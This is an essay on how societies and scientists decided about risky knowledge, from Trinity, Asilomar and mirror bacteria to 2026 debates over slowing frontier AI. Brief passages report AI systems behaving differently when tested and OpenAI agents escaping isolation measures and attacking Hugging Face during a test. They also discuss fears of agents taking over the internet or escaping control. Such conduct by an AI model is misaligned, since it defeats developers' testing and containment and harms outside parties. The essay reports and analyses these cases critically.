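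Domestic animals may be a closer comparison in some ways. People bred dogs and horses for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and learned to live with them mainly through long experience. These animals have their own aims and can behave differently when their owner is watching. Unlike advanced AI, however, they can't write software or read about how their trainers plan to test them.

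Amodei's claim is therefore more plausible in a narrower form. People have often used things they didn't understand, but probably never anything that could do so many kinds of intellectual work, act on its own and change its behaviour when tested.

### Lessons that still apply

Aspirin's record is useful because the drug sold today is the same molecule that Bayer sold in 1899. Developers replace AI models every few months, so experience with one model is only partly relevant to the next. A hospital could gather evidence more like aspirin's by using one fixed version of a medical model for years and recording what happened to its patients. It would have to give up the improvements in newer versions, and the record would still be weak evidence about rare harms and new uses.

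Kelsey's decision suggests that it matters who has to provide the evidence. If the company must show that its product is safe, the public has some protection against dangers that nobody has identified yet. But this policy also delays useful products. Some patients would have suffered if regulators had kept aspirin off the market until Vane explained how it worked in 1971.

It also helps when people outside the company look for harm, including beyond the product itself. Lenz studied affected families, and Molina and Rowland studied the atmosphere. Neither investigation needed the manufacturer's permission. The public could likewise learn about some effects of AI from hospital admissions, school results or fraud reports, even if companies kept their models secret.

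Governments restricted CFCs and thalidomide before scientists had worked out all the details, so full understanding isn't necessary for effective control. Cheng reaches a similar conclusion about AI and recommends limiting what a system can access, because such limits don't depend on knowing what happens inside it. This seems right, but it is harder than controlling a drug because an AI system can look for ways around its limits. OpenAI's agents got past the company's isolation measures in July 2026 and again in September.

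## Three scientific decisions made before the risks were known

The chemists who introduced CFCs had no warning about the ozone layer. But sometimes scientists foresee a possible catastrophe, and someone has to decide whether to go on. In 1945, physicists tested an atomic bomb after some had worried that it might set fire to the air. In 1974, biologists put off certain experiments with DNA until they knew more about the dangers. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked others not to begin making a new kind of bacterium.

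### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942, about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons when Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If this energy made the surrounding air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical physicists, recalled that the question "caused great excitement".

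Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* places this visit in July 1943, a year later than Bethe did. The two men feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they decided to continue the work and have the risk calculated in the meantime. Bethe had already found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". He said that his finding soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer, but that Compton never saw his calculations.

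A few scientists in a secret military project therefore made the decision, and the public heard little about it before 1959. In Germany, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely. According to Nautilus, Heisenberg didn't give him a clear answer.

### The energy balance

Fusion would heat a patch of very hot air, but the air would also lose heat, because electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Most of this radiation would escape. The fire could spread only if fusion added energy faster than radiation removed it. On average, fusion gives each nitrogen nucleus energy at the rate

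½ N σ v Q,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, v is the speed at which they meet, and Q is the energy that one fusion releases. The half is there because each fusion involves two nuclei.

The physicists knew the other quantities well enough, but nobody had measured σ for nitrogen. They could estimate an upper limit by assuming that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. Even with assumptions like this, a wartime calculation found that the losses were 60 times the gains at about 35 billion degrees. That temperature is roughly 100 times what the physicists expected even in a hydrogen bomb at ignition.

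Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the argument in a report, LA-602. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) dates it to August 1946, a year after the first test, so the people who approved the test presumably relied on earlier versions of the work. LA-602 found that energy losses always exceeded gains, although only by a small factor at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. To make enough air that hot, a bomb would have to burn well over 1,000 tonnes of nuclear material completely, whereas the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

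Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The word "likely" was probably deliberate, as it fits the caution in the rest of their report. They called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also noted that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. In 1947, the project's official historian wrote more confidently that "science and common sense" ruled out ignition.

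The test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Bethe said that he did not think about ignition at all that morning and worried only about whether the bomb would work. But James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, recalled in his *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* (1945) that the flash was so much longer and brighter than he expected that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

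Later evidence strongly supported the calculation. By 1975, physicists had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Batzel, who directed the Livermore laboratory, reported a new simulation. It assumed a 375-megaton explosion, over seven times the size of the largest ever tested, and nitrogen that reacted much more readily than it really does. The reactions in the air still stopped after producing less than 2.5% of the bomb's own energy. Batzel's laboratory designed nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in this answer, but other physicists could check the measurements.

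### Three chances in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an article based on an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus, she wrote that he would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time of the project, so a risk at that limit would mean 0.000003 × 2.3 billion = 6,900 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. This figure is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which ignition killed nobody and one in which it killed everyone.

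It isn't clear that Compton ever set such a limit. Horgan gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about a ninth of that limit and would mean about 770 expected deaths. Nautilus casts doubt on how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 book almost word for word. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood him, and wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

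Bethe was right that the bomb wouldn't ignite the air, but before the test it still made sense to ask how likely the calculation was to contain a mistake. Physicists made a serious mistake in 1954, when they overlooked a reaction in lithium and the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb turned out about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. An error of that size wouldn't have overturned the ignition calculation, which had a large margin at any temperature the first bomb could reach, but a prediction based on best estimates has no such margin.

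Compton's reason for accepting any risk had also weakened by the time of the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier. Buck quoted him as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some scientists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread new genes. At a 1973 conference they asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem, and a committee of 11 scientists replied with a public letter in July 1974.

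In their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The group acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Unlike the physicists, it had no formula for an upper limit on the harm. It therefore asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, and it proposed an international meeting.

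*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, dates the conference to 24–27 February 1975. About 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and doctors, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. An encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference*, describes the conference's guidelines as the model for the NIH's.

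The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment kept the bacteria in the laboratory, for example with filtered air and sealed cabinets. Biological containment used weakened strains that could hardly survive anywhere else. If bacteria escaped in one experiment in 1,000, and an escaped strain had a one-in-a-million chance of establishing itself, both would happen in about one experiment in a billion, provided the two failures were independent. But a flood that wrecked the laboratory and carried the bacteria into a warm sewer might cause both at once.

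The NIH issued strict rules in 1976. To test one of the committee's original fears, researchers in a high-security laboratory then put the DNA of a virus that infects mice into *E. coli*. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. The test covered only one virus in one species, so it couldn't show that every experiment was safe, but several years of laboratory work had also passed without a known case of harm. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1979, and by 1982 genetically engineered bacteria were producing human insulin for people with diabetes.

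Nobody knew in 1974 that the feared harm wouldn't appear, though the pause may look unnecessary now. The voluntary delay lasted only about seven months for most of the work, which seems reasonable for the chance to find out more. The strict rules that followed delayed researchers longer than the pause did.

### Scientists judging their own case

The people who assessed recombinant DNA also wanted to use it. The 1974 letter cites forthcoming or unpublished work on recombinant DNA by four of its signatories. The conference's published conclusions, *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), express confidence that the technique will revolutionise molecular biology. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so the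 conference mostly discussed laboratory safety, the subject on which biologists could claim the most authority.

This criticism has some force, but not all of the scientists' interests favoured carrying on. The signatories were asking colleagues, and themselves, to give up experiments that might have made their careers. Few outsiders knew enough to raise the alarm. The conflict of interest was more troubling when the same community helped to decide how the work should resume.

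In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of local citizens to study it. After months of hearing from experts on both sides, the panel recommended that the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This suggests that the biologists' answer wasn't merely self-serving and that people outside the field could have taken part from the start.

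### The request not to make mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth normally uses only one form of each; its DNA, for example, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) puts the ability to make one at least a decade away, although early work had begun.

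In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should try to create mirror life. Its 38 authors included specialists from several fields and Nobel laureates. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that they were sceptical of the danger at first but became "deeply concerned". Immune systems might not recognise a mirror bacterium, so it could spread widely and cause lethal infections in many plant and animal species, including humans.

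They argued from known biology, without testing a real organism. Researchers can test some steps of the argument without making anything alive, for example by checking how immune defences respond to individual mirror molecules. But nobody can observe how a mirror bacterium would behave in a forest without first making one, and if it spread, people probably couldn't undo that. If everyone follows the advice, nobody may ever learn whether the danger was as great as they feared.

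Some of the people making the request were giving up work of their own. Common Dreams reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working on a mirror cell before she "changed track". Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science about the dangers* (2024) explains that mirror organisms could be useful because they would resist biological degradation. This resistance is also part of what makes them dangerous.

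Support for restraint then grew beyond the original authors. In February 2025, scientists and others returned to Asilomar for the conference's 50th anniversary and discussed mirror life, among other topics. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium the same year. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, described in a Think Global Health article, that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. The article warns that self-restraint by scientists isn't enough, because it would be hard to stop a determined person with bad intentions once the technology existed. It calls for lasting policy while the technology is still out of reach.

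### Whether the risks of AI can be calculated, tested or avoided

Physicists could calculate the risk at Trinity because they feared one well-defined process, and known laws limited the energy it could release. Advanced AI has no equivalent calculation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved under what conditions an incomplete goal leads to harm in their model, but applying the result to a real system would require knowing what the system is maximising and what its goal leaves out. The closest match to Trinity is probably the verified networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but those networks were small and the danger was exactly defined. An AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe is a judgement, and nobody can recalculate it the way Livermore recalculated the nitrogen reactions.

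Biologists could test the risk of recombinant DNA by exposing a few mice to the suspected danger behind several barriers. A bad result would have been informative and probably harmless to people. AI developers can do something similar, and OpenAI's tests revealed problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. But some AI systems, unlike bacteria, can recognise an experiment or look for a way through the barriers. Developers can therefore test only some of AI's risks this way, mainly faults they already know how to provoke.

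People can still avoid creating mirror bacteria because none exist, hardly anyone's income depends on them, and there is a fairly clear line between making a mirror molecule and making a living cell. It is too late to avoid AI altogether, since AI systems already have hundreds of millions of users. But developers could decide not to train more powerful systems, and that training would be hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity.

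The point at which to stop is much less clear with AI, because each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last. A company that stops also has no assurance that its rivals will. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

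## Ethical arguments about pursuing risky knowledge

Developers who can't calculate a risk or fully test for it still have to decide whether to go on. If they mean well and the result is terrible, have they done wrong? Immanuel Kant gave the best-known defence of good intentions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) quotes his claim that a good will that achieved nothing would still shine "like a jewel", because its worth doesn't depend on its effects.

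For Kant, a good will requires using every means within a person's control, and he explicitly excluded a mere wish. A developer who wants patients to be healthy but skips an affordable safety test doesn't have a good will in this sense.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, reply that the designers' kindness does not help a poisoned patient. Since nobody knows the consequences in advance, many judge a decision by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose releasing a model has a 99% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 2,000 units of harm. The expected value is 9.9 − 20 = −10.1, so by this standard the release is a bad decision even though it will probably turn out well.

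### Blame and luck

People also blame each other for how things turn out. Suppose two normally careful drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver hits a child in the road. Most people blame that driver more, although he had no control over where the child was. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this moral luck. It conflicts with the plausible principle that we should judge people only for what they can control.

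The law isn't consistent about this either. American courts usually punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the victim survived only because he tripped. But the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws, prescribes the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggests that a murderer is responsible for more than someone who tries and fails, but isn't more blameworthy.

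Amodei (2026) reasons similarly about AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He acknowledges that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he thinks every leading AI company should act as if the attack had been its own. This seems right to the extent that luck explains why some incidents were less severe. If two companies isolate their agents equally badly, both have the same reason to improve, even if only one company's agents harm someone.

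### Developers who say they don't understand their systems

A harm is unforeseeable if a reasonable person in the same position couldn't have anticipated it. In 1930, for example, the damage CFCs would do to the ozone layer was unforeseeable. People are negligent if they take an unreasonable risk that they should have noticed but didn't. They are reckless if they know about the risk and take it anyway without a good enough reason. A driver who forgets to have his brakes checked is negligent, but he is reckless if he knows they are failing and drives anyway.

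In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $1 million test would prevent a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, P × L is $5 million, so skipping the test is negligent.

Amodei has said publicly that people don't understand how their own AI systems work. A developer who has said that can't plausibly claim that nobody could have foreseen surprises. But the admission doesn't prove recklessness, because a risk can be small or worth taking even if nobody understands the mechanism. For example, Bayer sold aspirin without knowing how it worked, and that alone didn't make selling it reckless.

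A specific warning is more serious. In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if the chance of $200 billion in damage were only 1%, Hand's formula would justify spending up to $2 billion on precautions that removed the risk. A company would be reckless if it believed this warning and still gave similar agents poorly guarded internet access.

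A company that never investigates its models has no forecast of harm to ignore, but it is still negligent if a reasonable developer would have investigated. Blaming only the companies that publish their worries would reward the others for keeping quiet.

Amodei accepts that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would apply this even to companies that follow every AI regulation. Reasonable care is hard to define when nobody in the industry fully understands the product. Comparing a company with its rivals isn't enough, since they may all be careless. In a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the owner of the tugboats liable for not having working radios, although most tugboat owners didn't provide them.

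### Freedom of inquiry and responsibility

Some scientists think weighing the consequences of research shouldn't be their job. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that scientists would lose the freedom they need to make discoveries if society held them responsible for every use of those discoveries. Nobody can predict which knowledge will be useful, and officials who have the power to forbid dangerous research may also use it to block research that is merely embarrassing.

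These are good reasons to protect the discussion and publication of ideas. They apply less well to experiments that can harm people who never agreed to take part. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had used the results.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003) that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. This duty covers only consequences they could reasonably foresee. She also argues that scientists keep more of their freedom by accepting this responsibility. If they refuse to consider the consequences of their work, someone else has to do so, and that person would need to supervise their decisions closely.

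Douglas also thinks that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose wrongly calling a model safe does 100 times as much harm as wrongly calling it unsafe. Then a developer should call it safe only if the probability that it is safe exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. A developer who requires only 95% confidence has made a moral judgement about the two errors, perhaps without noticing.

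### How much weight to give the worse forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give more weight to the worse one. He reasoned that people can live without a hoped-for improvement but can't recover from human extinction, and that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that it could also escape human control. Under Jonas's rule, people should act on the second forecast as long as it is a serious possibility, even if the first is more likely.

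The precautionary principle, a related idea, has weaker and stronger versions. Governments adopted a weaker version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to that version. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

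Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing also carries risks. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Jonas's rule has the same difficulty, because someone who fears that an authoritarian state will build AI first can forecast disaster from stopping as well as from continuing.

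Comparing the risks can still favour delay. If AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and a six-week delay postpones all of this benefit by six weeks, about 115,000 more people will die. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 14 in a million. This calculation doesn't show that a delay would lower the chance by that much, and a delay could even raise it if a less careful developer took the lead. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

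In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before people know its harmful effects. By the time they do, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, makes it harder to decide whether to pursue risky knowledge. Collingridge advised favoring technologies that people can monitor and cheaply correct if they turn out to be a mistake.

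Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. He may be right about what researchers can learn, but a slowdown also costs more now. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the largest such sale in history. Its new shareholders presumably expect it to grow.

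### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions offer even less protection when several developers, rather than one, can each decide whether to pursue a risky project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if several altruistic people each act on their own judgement, they will undertake a risky project more often than is best. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

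Suppose five well-meaning groups are considering a project that would affect everyone. Its true value is −1, so it would do slightly more harm than good. Each group's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A group will think the project is good if its error is greater than +1, or half a standard deviation, and the chance of that is 31%. The chance that all five groups refuse is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 84%. With 20 groups, it is over 99.9%.

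*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, a group that finds that it alone wants to go ahead should suspect that it has made the largest error.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone, and consider several ways to follow it. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Each group can also become more cautious on its own, without talking to the others. In the example, if each group acted only when its estimate exceeded about 1.9, the chance that any of them went ahead would fall from 84% to 31%, the same as for a single group. Or they can defer to a joint decision, even when they disagree with it. The joint decision could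 follow several rules:

| Rule | Chance of going ahead if the true value is −1 | If the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 84% | 99.7% |
| A majority must approve | 17% | 83% |
| The average estimate must be positive | 13% | 87% |
| All five must approve | 0.3% | 16% |

Requiring everyone's approval would block most good projects along with the bad ones. A majority vote or an average would work much better in this example, but either would still block some good projects.

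An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without society's consent. It quotes Bostrom and his colleagues admitting that history doesn't clearly support their principle against acting alone. A scientist with an unpopular but correct idea also acts alone. But history is an unreliable guide to catastrophes that nobody would survive, and the principle matters most when one group can take an irreversible action, such as releasing a dangerous model's weights to the public.

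Averaging also doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If all five groups overestimate the project's value by 1 because they all stand to profit from it, the average estimate is positive 50% of the time instead of 13%. Agreement among AI companies that their work is worthwhile is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among people with nothing to gain.

### Building dangerous technology because others will

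The curse also seems to give careful developers a reason to go ahead. If one of five groups will probably build the technology anyway, it seems better for the most careful group to do it. Williams described a similar problem for an individual in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the work with more enthusiasm. The consequences seem to favour accepting, but Williams thought this reasoning left out George's special responsibility for his own actions.

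Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the fullest case for Anthropic's approach. He assumes that many organisations can build powerful AI, and argues that the danger depends on how they build it. In his view, a careful company can publish safety techniques for others to copy, and can attract the best staff through its good practices, which pushes rivals to adopt the same practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes it makes AI safer overall than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

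This is a much better argument than "someone else would do it anyway", which could excuse almost anything. But if George takes the job, the laboratory has the same number of chemists and works more slowly, whereas a new leading company like Anthropic adds a competitor. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured how much a careful company's example reduces the risk of a catastrophe or how much the extra competition increases it, but the two effects could cancel out. If the risk would be 10% without the company and its example reduces this to 8%, competition that then raises the risk by a quarter would bring it back to 10%.

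OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators is some evidence for the Race to the Top. Both companies said in September that they would give evaluators access similar to an employee's. However, Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access they provide falls short of that, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find out in time.

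Other critics question the claim that China would otherwise lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

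Whether a company can slow down without losing out also depends on what its rivals expect from racing. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 1 instead of 3. But if fear of a catastrophe lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, each would rather slow down, provided it trusts the other to do so too. Inspections could then solve the problem by letting each company check that the other has slowed down.

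The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a formal model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case the model covers, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. The article says Amodei assumes this case and relies on export controls to keep China behind, whereas the solution in the model is for the laggard to take the danger more seriously. That would favour sharing evidence about incidents. Inspections would also be difficult, because satellites can be used to count missiles but not to tell whether a data centre is training a new AI model or answering users' questions.

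### What companies and their staff did in 2026

In February, Anthropic changed its own promise to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy specified the safeguards required at each level of capability, and committed the company to pause development if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic (2026) presented the third version as a way to keep what had worked and become more accountable. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had cut back its safety commitments because of competitive pressure. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz) calls that account oversimplified but not wrong. If that account is broadly right, the argument that others will build advanced AI anyway weakened the company's promise to stop. Competition also tempts companies to cut corners, so people most need such promises to hold when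 companies are competing.

An Anthropic employee defended the change in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but conceded that the company was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". One commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the commitment in exactly this way more than a dozen times. A company may be right to drop a promise that would do more harm than good, but outsiders now have less reason to rely on Anthropic's future promises.

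In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, didn't think the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

Employees then made a joint appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy saved by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that it had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Amodei was among the signatories. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes their request for "technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted to be able to slow down if necessary but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They also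 acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei went further on 12 September, calling for slower progress through outside evaluators, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually agreements with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

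Critics also asked whether Amodei was the right person to propose a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that even if his concern is genuine, the head of the company winning the race shouldn't set its speed. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also grants that he may have good intentions, but expects costly rules to protect Anthropic from new competitors. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Both criticisms are good reasons for someone other than the companies to choose the evaluators and set the rules, though neither shows that a slowdown would be a mistake.

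On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. The delay was modest, since METR's time horizons would grow by about 27% in six weeks at the recent rate of progress, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. But the company postponed the training without waiting for its rivals or the law, so at least a short slowdown was feasible.

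Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study each model first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and doesn't think self-regulation is enough. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI systems could become.

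Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security aren't good enough by January. If it did so while a rival went ahead, that would be much better evidence that it is willing to stop than the promise in his essay.
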